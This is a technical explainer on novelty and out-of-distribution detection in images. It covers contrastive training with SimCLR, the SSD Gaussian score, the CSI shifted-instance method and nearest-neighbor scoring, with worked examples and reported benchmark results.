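# Contrastive representation learning with nearest-neighbor scoring for novelty detection

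## What novelty detection asks and how it is measured

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input resembles a model's training data. It is needed because a classifier that sorts food photographs into dishes will label even a selfie as a dish, perhaps with high confidence. A novelty detector adds the option of rejecting the selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and a more serious one, a self-driving car that should hand control to a person when its camera picks up something absent from its training data.

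One family of image novelty detectors works in two steps. First, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. The network is trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the lists for related images together and pushes those for other images apart. The detector then measures the distance from a new image's list to those of the nearest training images, and treats a large distance as a sign of novelty. A major argument for the method is that this second step does not assume the training data follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

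### The task and its three settings

Inputs from the distribution behind the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel. A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and rejects x when the score passes a threshold. The task is hard because the detector has only ID data to learn from. Novel inputs can differ from the training data in endlessly many ways, and Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, warn that training on any particular collection of OOD examples may bias the detector. The threshold can also be set without OOD examples. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, score held-out ID images and set the threshold so that a required share of them, typically 95%, is accepted.

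Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data: semantic shift, where it belongs to a new class, and covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the image looks different. Most work on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift. Whether a detector should also reject an image for covariate shift depends on its use. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited benchmark, notes that a blurry photograph of a dog is still a dog. A dog classifier should therefore try to recognize it, but a medical system might reasonably refuse a blurry image.

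Tack and colleagues test their detector in three settings, which differ in what the training set contains.

- **One class, no labels.** The training images all show one kind of thing. Researchers build this test from an ordinary labeled dataset. With ten classes they run ten experiments, each time training on a single class (airplanes, say) and treating the other nine as novel, and then average the results.
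- **Many classes, no labels.** The training set is a whole dataset without its labels, and the novel images come from other datasets.
- **Many classes, with labels.** The data are the same, but the labels are available in training, and the system usually has to classify the ID images as well as reject the rest.

The main argument for training without labels is that labels cost money. Labels also change what a network learns, so results from training with labels need to be tested again without them, and vice versa.

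The terms for these tasks overlap. According to Yang and colleagues, novelty detection looks for new classes and usually treats them as material for further learning, while anomaly detection also covers surface faults, such as defects on factory parts. Open-set recognition and OOD detection also require classifying the familiar inputs. Outlier detection has no separate training set and looks for unusual items within a single dataset. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead define novelty detection as the one-class case with a clean training set, and anomaly detection as allowing a few abnormal images in that set. Tack and colleagues treat novelty, anomaly and OOD detection as one task. Both survey groups acknowledge that researchers use the terms interchangeably, so an experiment's setting is a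 better guide to what it tested than the term used for it.

### From image to embedding

A deep image classifier consists of an encoder and a final linear layer. The encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns the image's pixels into a vector called an embedding. The linear layer turns the embedding into one number per class, called a logit. The encoder's output is called the penultimate layer because it comes just before the final one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), an embedding has 512 numbers.

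The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence instead of embeddings. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the outputs add up to one, like probabilities. The largest output is the maximum softmax probability, and a low value suggests an OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and new detectors are still expected to outperform it.

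Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed that the top softmax probability badly misleads as a measure of confidence. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which exaggerates small differences between them. With three classes, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 79%, and doubling the first logit to 4 raises it to 96%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions had an average top probability of 91%. The baseline still works because real digits tend to get even higher values, and a detector only needs to rank them above the noise.

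A deeper problem with relying on a classifier, which also affects the embedding, is that training to tell classes apart rewards the network only for features that do so. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with points in a plane. Two classes differ along the horizontal axis, so a classifier can ignore the vertical one. If it does, it cannot tell that a point far above both classes is novel. Contrastive training teaches the network to tell individual images apart, even within a class, and in this toy example the network retains information about the vertical axis.

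For contrastive training, researchers usually attach a small second network, the projection head, to the encoder. They apply the loss to the head's output, which has 128 numbers in the work of Sun and colleagues. After training, they commonly drop the head and measure distances between penultimate embeddings, though Tack and colleagues compute their score on the head's output.

Before distances are computed, each embedding is normalized, meaning it is divided by its length, which puts it on a sphere of radius one. This keeps the embedding's direction but discards its length. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10, and both become (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance between two normalized embeddings is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest neighbor by distance is also the nearest by angle. Discarding length is debatable, because Tack and colleagues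 found that it helps separate ID from OOD images after contrastive training, and they multiply it into their score.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector has scored 20 ID images and 20 OOD images by distance, with these made-up results.

| Distance | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random OOD image looks more novel than a random ID image. The 20 OOD and 20 ID images here form 400 pairs. Each of the 15 OOD images at 0.8 lies farther out than 19 ID images, giving 285 correctly ordered pairs. The four at 0.4 each lie farther out than the ten ID images at 0.2, adding 40 pairs, and the one at 0.1 adds none. The AUROC is 325/400, or about 81%.

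Perfect ordering gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A value far below 50% means that the detector usually rates novel inputs as more familiar than normal ones. Sehwag and colleagues report 2.5% for an autoencoder trained on small photographs of objects and tested on house numbers. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds images, and poor rebuilding is treated as the sign of novelty. This one rated nearly every house number as more familiar than the objects.

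AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. In the table, a threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images (95%) and five of the 20 OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%.

Papers can also use the name FPR95 for the percentage of ID images rejected by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. With the same detector and scores, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images takes a threshold of 0.3. Ten of the 20 ID images score above 0.3, so FPR95 under this definition is 50%.

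Papers differ in which group they count as "positive". Sun and colleagues, Yang and colleagues in their survey, and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024) use the ID images, while Zhang and colleagues state that OpenOOD v1.5 uses the OOD images. Yixuan Li co-wrote the survey, the benchmark paper and the nearest-neighbor paper, so even papers that share an author differ. The choice does not affect AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the two groups and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. FPR95 figures within one table are safe to compare, but comparing figures from different papers requires checking the definitions first.

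Neither measure depends on how rare novel inputs are. If one input in a thousand is novel, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about 50 false alarms for every novel input. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the mix of ID and OOD images in the test.

### The datasets, near and far

Four image collections come up again and again:

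- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 finer classes.
- SVHN, for Street View House Numbers, consists of photographed digits and mostly serves as the novel data.
- ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

The difficulty of a test depends on how the novel inputs relate to the training data. Winkens and colleagues call novel inputs near-OOD when they are meaningfully similar to the training data and far-OOD when the two are unrelated. They expect near-OOD inputs to matter more in practice because, for example, a medical system will encounter unusual combinations of diseases more often than a completely broken sensor. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which includes cats and dogs, the leopards in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD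 and the oranges are far-OOD. Benchmarks, however, generally classify whole datasets. Zhang and colleagues count all of CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, and SVHN as far-OOD.

For CIFAR, their rule is based on what the images show. That rule becomes ambiguous with the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so there they sort the test sets by how well existing detectors do on them. "Near" then means little more than "hard", and using the label to explain why detectors struggle would be circular. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead uses a cutoff on how readily classifiers confuse the novel images with the training classes, and needs a mixed category for pairs that fall on both sides.

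The test sets have also had faults. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artifacts in two popular sets of resized images, which made the images easy to detect regardless of their content, and they released corrected versions. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their near-OOD sets because they overlapped with CIFAR. On the corrected tests, the old baseline, maximum softmax probability, still has much room for improvement. *RankOOD* (2025) lists its AUROC as 88% for near-OOD images against CIFAR-10, but its FPR95 is 48%.

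### From database outliers to deep neighbors

Scoring by distance to neighbors is much older than deep learning. *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) traces the idea to Knorr and Ng, whose papers include *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets* (1998). Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced the form still in use in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), where they ranked every point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor and labeled the highest-ranked points outliers. In 2002, Angiulli and Pizzuti replaced the k-th distance with the average over all k neighbors. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) presents both versions. Distance-based methods were already appealing because they didn't require assumptions about how the data were distributed. In a NASA paper, Schwabacher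 and colleagues observe that the joint distribution of a large real-world database is hard to characterize, and they identify computing time as the drawback of using distances instead.

Nearest-neighbor distances work poorly on raw pixels, so the method became useful for images only once good embeddings were available. In February 2020, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen's *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* used an encoder already trained on ImageNet and scored images by their average squared distance to the nearest training embeddings, mainly in the one-class setting. Contrastive detectors followed that July. Winkens and colleagues added a contrastive loss to an ordinary classifier and scored embeddings with a fitted Gaussian, while Tack and colleagues used similarity to the single nearest training image. In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues showed that a contrastive encoder and a Gaussian could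 work without labels.

In 2022, Sun and colleagues applied the k-th neighbor distance to labeled multi-class detection, using normalized embeddings and no Gaussian model. They call theirs the first study to demonstrate nearest-neighbor distance for OOD detection. Bergman and colleagues had used nearest-neighbor distance for one-class anomaly detection two years earlier, so the claim holds only if OOD detection is treated as a separate problem. Sun and colleagues' new contribution was to compare the Gaussian score directly with the neighbor distance on the same contrastively trained network.

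## Contrastive training without labels, and the Gaussian score of SSD

SSD, the label-free Gaussian detector of Sehwag and colleagues, trains its encoder with SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Tack and colleagues also built their detector on SimCLR, so the SimCLR loss is worth explaining in detail.

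### The SimCLR loss

SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each, called views, by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The two views of one image form a positive pair. For each view, the 2(N − 1) views of the other images serve as negatives. SSD uses batches of 512 images, so each view has one positive and 1,022 negatives.

The network has to pick out each view's partner, and the alterations determine which clues it can use. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph usually have such similar colors that a color histogram is enough to tell images apart. A network could therefore solve the task by color and learn little else. Distorting the colors removes this shortcut, so the network has to use other features, such as shape.

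Every view passes through the encoder and then the projection head. SimCLR compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Write s(i, k) for the similarity between views i and k, and let j be the partner of i. Dividing every similarity by the temperature τ and applying a softmax across the batch gives

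p = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ),

where exp(x) is e to the power x and the sum runs over every view k except i itself. One can read p as the probability that the network gives to the right partner. The loss for view i is −log p (the natural logarithm), and training minimizes its average over all 2N views. This is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, except that each image in the batch is a class of its own. Its full name is the normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy, or NT-Xent.

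Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner, and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 with two negatives.

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(0.9/τ), partner | 6.05 | 8,103 |
| exp(0.5/τ), harder negative | 2.72 | 148 |
| exp(0.1/τ), easier negative | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| Probability p of the partner | 61% | 98% |
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The similarities are the same in both columns, but the loss is almost zero at the lower temperature. A low temperature is said to saturate the loss because it brings the loss close to zero while the network could still improve the arrangement. The slope of the loss drives training, and for the positive pair its size is (1 − p)/τ. This is 0.79 at temperature 0.5 and 0.18 at 0.1, so the pull between the two views is about four times weaker at the lower temperature.

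Saturation sets in later in a real batch, which has far more than two negatives. Suppose a well-trained network gives a view a similarity of 1 with its partner and 0 with all 1,022 negatives. The loss would be 0.05 at temperature 0.1, but 4.9 at temperature 0.5, which would still push the network strongly to refine its features.

### What the temperature changes

Temperature also determines how much the loss concentrates on pushing away the harder negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that the push on each negative is proportional to exp(s/τ). In the example, the harder negative receives 69% of the total push at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Some concentration helps. When Wang and Liu gave every negative an equal push, as an extremely high temperature does, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings fell from 83% to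 75% on CIFAR-10.

Too much concentration on the hardest negatives also does damage, because the hardest negatives for a photograph of a dog are likely to be other dogs. A very low temperature pushes these apart and breaks up groups that belong together. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss comes to depend only on the nearest negative and is zero when the partner is closer. Wang and Liu trained a network on this limiting loss, and it learned nothing useful.

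Sehwag and colleagues measured the effect on novelty detection, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the novel data.

| Temperature | Classification accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 76.7% | 71.6% |
| 0.1 | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.5% | 89.5% |

They attribute the decline at low temperatures to saturation. That may well be right, but the damage to hard negatives would cause the same decline, and the experiment doesn't show which is responsible. It also tested no temperature above 0.5, so it doesn't show which temperature is best. Classification results suggest that no single temperature is best in every case. Of the temperatures Chen and colleagues tried, 0.5 worked best on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, while Wang and Liu got their best results at 0.2 or 0.3.

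### Why unseen images might land elsewhere

The loss involves only training images, so any effect on novel images is incidental. Sehwag and colleagues argue that this effect should be helpful. To recognize a heavily distorted image among a thousand others, an encoder has to learn many of the traits that matter in its training data, so an image without those traits should get an unusual embedding. For example, an encoder trained on airplanes, cats and trucks might respond to wings, fur and wheels, none of which appear in a photograph of a house number.

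This is plausible, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. No house number ever appears in a batch, so the network could map one to the same place as the trucks without increasing the loss.

The loss doesn't determine which training images end up near each other. Wang and Liu point out that if two images swap places on the sphere, along with their views, the loss stays the same. It is therefore the same whether the dogs are grouped together or scattered among the trucks. Trained networks do tend to group similar images, which Wang and Liu attribute to the heavy distortions and the network's capacity for abstraction.

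In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) raise a different worry, that contrastive training can make distance useless as a sign of novelty. With a very large number of negatives, the part of the loss that pushes embeddings apart is lowest when the training images cover the sphere evenly, and every novel image then has a training image close by. They consider this a particular problem when the training set holds only one class, and recommend moderate batch sizes to limit it.

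This objection is weaker for SSD because the loss acts on the output of the projection head, while SSD measures distances on the output of the encoder, which retains more information. Chen and colleagues trained a network with random quarter turns among its alterations, then tried to recover the rotation of each image. They got it right 68% of the time from the encoder's output but only 26% of the time from the head's output, where guessing would give 25%. An even spread of outputs at the head therefore doesn't imply an even spread at the encoder.

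Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that training without labels can make new labels undetectable. Suppose an image carries two independent kinds of information, one that is enough to solve the training task and another that determines the label. An encoder that keeps only the minimum information required for the task will keep nothing about the label, so no score computed from its embeddings can recognize a new label. Real encoders keep more than the minimum, and the two kinds of information are rarely fully independent, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

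Their experiments suggest that some real tasks come close to it. They took datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes, held out a random quarter of the classes as novel, and trained on the rest. SimCLR with SSD's score reached an AUROC of 55.0% on expressions, 52.7% on cars and 64.4% on food. The maximum softmax probability of a classifier trained with labels reached 70.8%, 69.2% and 78.8%, respectively. In the expression dataset, for example, an encoder can tell people apart by their faces without detecting whether they are smiling. The car dataset has only about 8,000 training images, which may have limited the encoder, but the food dataset is roughly nine times larger and shows a similar gap.

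When CIFAR images were the novel data instead, SimCLR with a neighbor score achieved at least 98% on all three datasets. So contrastive training without labels can work very well when the novel images differ in many ways, but fail when they differ only in a trait the training task never required.

### Measuring distance in units of spread

Once the encoder is trained, SSD normalizes the training embeddings and groups them into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of m centers and keeps moving the centers to the middle of their groups. For each cluster it computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The score of a new embedding z is its squared Mahalanobis distance to a cluster,

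d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

using whichever cluster gives the smallest value.

The formula is easier to understand if the axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction. If y is how far the new embedding lies from the mean along a direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of y²/λ over all directions, while the squared Euclidean distance is the sum of y².

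In an example with two directions, the wide one has a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) and the narrow one has a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02). Image A lies 0.2 from the mean along the wide direction, and image B lies 0.1 from the mean along the narrow one.

| | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.2 | 0.2²/0.04 = 1 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.1²/0.0004 = 25 |

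Euclidean distance ranks A as more novel, but A is only one standard deviation out, like many training images. B is five standard deviations out, which is very unusual, so Mahalanobis distance ranks B as more novel.

This matters only if novel images stand out along the directions in which training images vary little. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by trying to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 along one eigenvector at a time. The directions with the largest variance, which dominate Euclidean distance, separated the two datasets worst, probably because training images vary so widely along them that novel images fall well within the same range.

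Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, had found a similar result in a classifier trained with labels on CIFAR-10. They separated the nine directions with the most variance, which hold about 70% of the total, from the other 503. The nine alone classified images as accurately as all 512 directions, at 94.1%, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. Yet those 503 were better at detecting SVHN images, with an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly above the full distance, compared with 88.1% for the nine. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) goes further and keeps only the directions with the least variance, on the grounds that the defects it aims to detect are subtle.

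The clusters turned out to be unnecessary. SSD uses a ResNet, which processes an image in successive blocks of layers. Adding clusters improved detection with embeddings from the first three blocks but worsened it with embeddings from the last block. Because the last block gave the best results overall, Sehwag and colleagues used a single cluster in all their main experiments. They chose this setting using CIFAR-100 as the novel data, so the choice did rely on OOD images, but they kept it fixed for every other test.

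In practice, SSD therefore fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the whole training set, even when it contains ten classes of object. Ranking images by this distance is the same as ranking them by the density of the fitted Gaussian, whether or not the embeddings follow one. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried the same simplification on their classifier, which was trained with labels. They replaced the separate class means with a single overall mean, and the AUROC stayed at 93.9%. Modeling the classes separately gains little if the signal lies mostly in directions that have little to do with class.

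### Results on small images

For the main experiments, Sehwag and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet for 500 passes through the data at a temperature of 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same network with labels for the same number of passes and also scored its embeddings by Mahalanobis distance. They gave the labeled network an advantage by reporting its best result across different numbers of clusters and the true classes. The table also includes results from scoring by the labeled network's maximum softmax probability. All figures are AUROC in percent.

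| Training data | Novel data | SSD, no labels | Labels, Mahalanobis | Labels, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.6 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9 | 94.5 | 78.9 |

On CIFAR-10, SSD matches the labeled network without using labels. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SSD reaches 69.6%, while labeled features with the same Gaussian score reach only 55.3%, close to chance. The softmax score of a labeled network reaches 78.0% on the same pair, so labeled training does produce a useful signal, which the Gaussian score misses. The 55.3% is therefore better evidence about combining labeled features with the Gaussian score than about the effect of labels in general.

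The 69.6% result is not good in absolute terms either. The FPR95, here the share of novel images accepted, is 89%. Even on the easier pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it is 51%. SSD is close to reliable only on the house numbers, where the FPR95 is 2% after training on CIFAR-10.

Results on other novel datasets are mixed. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and photographs of textures as the novel images, SSD reached 82.9% and the labeled network 98.8%. With STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the novel images, SSD reached 94.8% and the labeled network 84.0%. Because SSD needs no labels, it could also train on 10,000 additional unlabeled images, which raised its score to over 99%. SSD is also unaffected by coarse labels. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five groups or two, the labeled detectors got considerably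 worse, presumably because coarse labels require fewer features.

Much of the performance comes from the contrastive loss. Replacing it with another label-free task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, lowered the average over the four pairs in the table from 88.7% to 80.9%. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the rotation task gave 50.1%, which is about chance level.

That advantage does not carry over to training on a single class. Sohn and colleagues compared the two tasks on one-class CIFAR-10, scoring both with a density estimate, and got 91.3% with rotation prediction and 89.0% with plain contrastive training. This fits their worry about even coverage, since pushing all the images apart makes less sense when they all show the same kind of thing.

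For this setting, Sehwag and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the embeddings toward the batch mean, and they lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1. SSD then averaged 90.0% over the ten classes, ranging from 82.7% for airplanes to 98.5% for automobiles. Tack and colleagues reached 94.3% on the same test.

Lowering the temperature was meant to make individual images less separate. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and Liu's finding that networks trained at lower temperatures spread their embeddings more evenly. Since the 90.0% reflects both changes, the benefit may have come from the penalty.

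### A few examples of the outliers

Sehwag and colleagues also built a few-shot version that uses one to five images from each class of the novel dataset. It fits a second Gaussian to these known outliers and subtracts an image's distance to them from its distance to the training data. An image therefore gets a high novelty score if it is far from the training data, close to the known outliers, or both.

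It is difficult to estimate a covariance matrix for embeddings of about two thousand numbers from as few as ten images. The few-shot version makes ten randomly altered copies of each example and uses a shrinkage estimator, which stabilizes the matrix by pulling it toward a simpler one. With five examples per class, these changes raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 78.3%. Shrinkage alone raised it to 77.1%.

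These figures belong in a separate column because the few-shot detector has seen examples of the outliers it faces in the test. That suits a factory that knows its common defects, but not a system that has to catch something nobody anticipated.

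## Shifted copies as negatives: the CSI method

Examples of the outliers a detector will face are rarely available for training, so Tack and colleagues make substitutes by altering the training images. Their method, CSI (contrasting shifted instances), uses changes such as rotation, which they call shifting transformations. Chen and colleagues had found that rotation can harm SimCLR when it is one of the alterations used to produce positive pairs, because the network then learns to treat a sideways dog and an upright dog as the same thing. CSI instead trains the network to tell the two apart, so that the rotated copy stands in for novel data.

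### The enlarged batch

CSI starts by making K versions of every image in the batch, one of which is the unchanged original. With rotation K is four, for turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It treats each version as a separate image, makes two views of it by cropping, flipping and changing the colors, and applies the SimCLR loss to the lot. The contrastive part of the loss is therefore

L_con = the average of −log p(i) over all views,

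where p(i) is, as in SimCLR, the softmax probability that the network gives to the partner of view i. The only change is that the softmax now runs over the enlarged batch.

Tack and colleagues used enlarged batches of 512 images, which means 128 photographs in four orientations and 1,024 views. Suppose one photograph shows a dog. It contributes eight views, two for each orientation. For the first upright view, the rest of the batch divides up like this:

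- The other upright view of the dog is the only positive.
- The six views of the dog turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees are negatives.
- The 1,016 views of the other 127 photographs are also negatives, whatever they show and whichever way up they are.

For a view of the dog rotated by 90 degrees, the positive is the other view with the same rotation, and the two upright views are among the negatives. So L_con separates the four orientations without marking any of them as the normal one.

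Only six of the 1,022 negatives are shifted copies of the same image, but they are probably among the hardest. A rotated dog has the same colors and fur as the upright one, so the network can't separate them by color and presumably has to learn something about how a dog's parts are arranged. Wang and Liu's analysis implies that the loss also pushes such similar negatives away most strongly.

A second loss makes the task explicit. A linear layer on top of the encoder predicts which turn each view has had. If q(i) is the probability it gives to the correct turn, then L_shift is the average of −log q(i) over all views. Guessing among four turns would give a loss of 1.39. The full objective is

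L_CSI = L_con + λ L_shift,

and Tack and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

### Choosing the transformation

A useful shift should produce images that look novel but still resemble real ones. Tack and colleagues measure this novelty with a quantity they call OOD-ness. They train an ordinary SimCLR network, treat transformed images as the novel data, and compute the AUROC for distinguishing them from the originals, so they need no real outliers.

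The CSI paper then tested six transformations on one-class CIFAR-10, using each to create extra positives in one test and negatives in another. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, the Sobel filter reduces the image to edges, and permutation cuts it into equal parts and shuffles them. The baseline, ordinary SimCLR, scored 87.9%.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC as positive | AUROC as negative |
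|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Permutation | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Treating rotated images as positives lowers the AUROC by 11.4 points, while treating them as negatives raises it by 6.4. All six transformations help as negatives, though four add less than 1.5 points. The two with the highest OOD-ness also give the highest AUROC, but OOD-ness is little use for ranking the others, since cutout comes third in OOD-ness and fifth in AUROC. OOD-ness also measures only half of the stated aim. Replacing every image with static would presumably give an OOD-ness close to 100%, so someone still has to judge whether the transformed images resemble real ones. Adding noise, blur or permutation to rotation raised the AUROC by at most another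 0.4 points, and Tack and colleagues used only rotation for simplicity.

The best shifting transformation depends on the data. A photograph of gravel looks much the same when rotated, so CSI with rotation would push apart images that are essentially alike. Tack and colleagues tested this by training on a dataset of textures and using textiles as the novel images. CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with Gaussian noise did better. They point out that steel surfaces and aerial photographs also look much the same when rotated, so rotation would be a risky default in a factory.

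### Stand-in outliers, or a less even spread?

Sohn and colleagues developed nearly the same training method at the same time, but their aim was to reduce the even spread over the sphere, which worried them in one-class training. If rotated copies also take up space on the sphere, the upright images can occupy a smaller part of it. Treating rotated copies as separate images raised their AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 89.0% to 92.5%. They also compared the projection head's outputs with points drawn evenly from a sphere, and found that the rotated copies made the outputs less even.

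Results with horizontal flips give some reason to prefer this explanation. A mirror image of a horse is still an ordinary picture of a horse, so it is a poor stand-in for novel data. Yet when Sohn and colleagues used flipped copies as the only extra images, the AUROC reached 90.7%. Using both rotations and flips gave 93.7%.

Tack and colleagues also tried using real images from outside the training distribution as negatives in the same way, and detection got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that the shifted copies work as stand-in outliers. They attribute the drop to the loss also having to separate the outside images from one another, which is unnecessary for detection. But the loss has to separate the rotated images from one another too, and the method works with those. The two explanations are compatible, and the larger gain from rotation than from blur or noise suggests that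 the kind of negative matters.

### Building the score

CSI computes its score on the output z of the projection head. The basic version multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the embedding:

s(x) = max over m of cos(z(x), z(x_m)) × ‖z(x)‖.

A high value means the image looks familiar. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 10 scores 9. One with a similarity of 0.95 and a length of 6 scores 5.7, so it looks more novel even though its nearest neighbor is closer.

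The full score adds three things, the first of which is a sum over the shifts. CSI rotates the test image by each of the four angles, compares each copy with training images rotated by the same angle, and adds the four scores. Before adding them, it divides each score by the average length of the training embeddings at that angle, so that no orientation dominates.

The second addition uses the layer that predicts the turn. For each of the four copies, CSI takes the logit for the correct turn and divides it by its average over the training images, then adds up the results. A network trained on dogs should recognize an upside-down dog more confidently than an upside-down truck.

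Finally, CSI averages the whole score over random crops and color changes of the test image. On one-class CIFAR-10, averaging over 40 random samples instead of 4 raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1%. Fixing the crop size at the middle of its range to avoid tiny crops brought it to 94.3%.

Tack and colleagues measured the parts of the method separately. Among the training losses, each paired with its own score, L_shift alone gave 88.6%, L_con alone gave 91.6% and the two together gave 94.3%. They also trained one network with the full loss and varied only the score:

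| Score | AUROC, one-class CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Basic score, one sample | 91.3 |
| Similarity and length, summed over shifts and averaged | 93.3 |
| Turn prediction, summed over shifts and averaged | 93.8 |
| Both | 94.3 |

About half of the improvement over plain SimCLR therefore comes from the training and half from the extra work at test time. The third row, which uses no neighbors, outperforms the second.

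The neighbor search also works well with far fewer points than the full training set. When Tack and colleagues replaced the training images with 1% as many cluster centers, the AUROC fell by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. For a single CIFAR-10 class, that means searching 50 centers instead of 5,000 images.

### Why familiar images get longer embeddings

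Length matters even though the contrastive loss depends only on cosine similarity, which ignores it. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening embeddings is an easy way to make two views more similar. If the views stay the same distance apart while both move away from the origin, the angle between them shrinks. For example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving both one unit to the right gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) and raises the similarity to 0.88.

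The geometry is correct, but it doesn't show that the loss favors length. Doubling both original vectors also lengthens them, yet their similarity stays at 0.6. In the example, the similarity rises only because the move also turns the vectors toward each other.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) give a better explanation in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. They prove that the gradient of a loss based on cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding. By Pythagoras's theorem, a training step applied to the embedding therefore makes it longer. For example, an embedding of length 1 that moves 0.1 sideways ends up with length √1.01, or about 1.005. On this account, length builds up as a by-product of training where the network gets the most updates.

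In a simulation with four classes, Draganov and colleagues found that embeddings in crowded regions were longer. When they made some classes more common than others, those classes had longer embeddings. Length would then be a rough measure of how much similar data the network was trained on, which is close to what a novelty detector needs to estimate.

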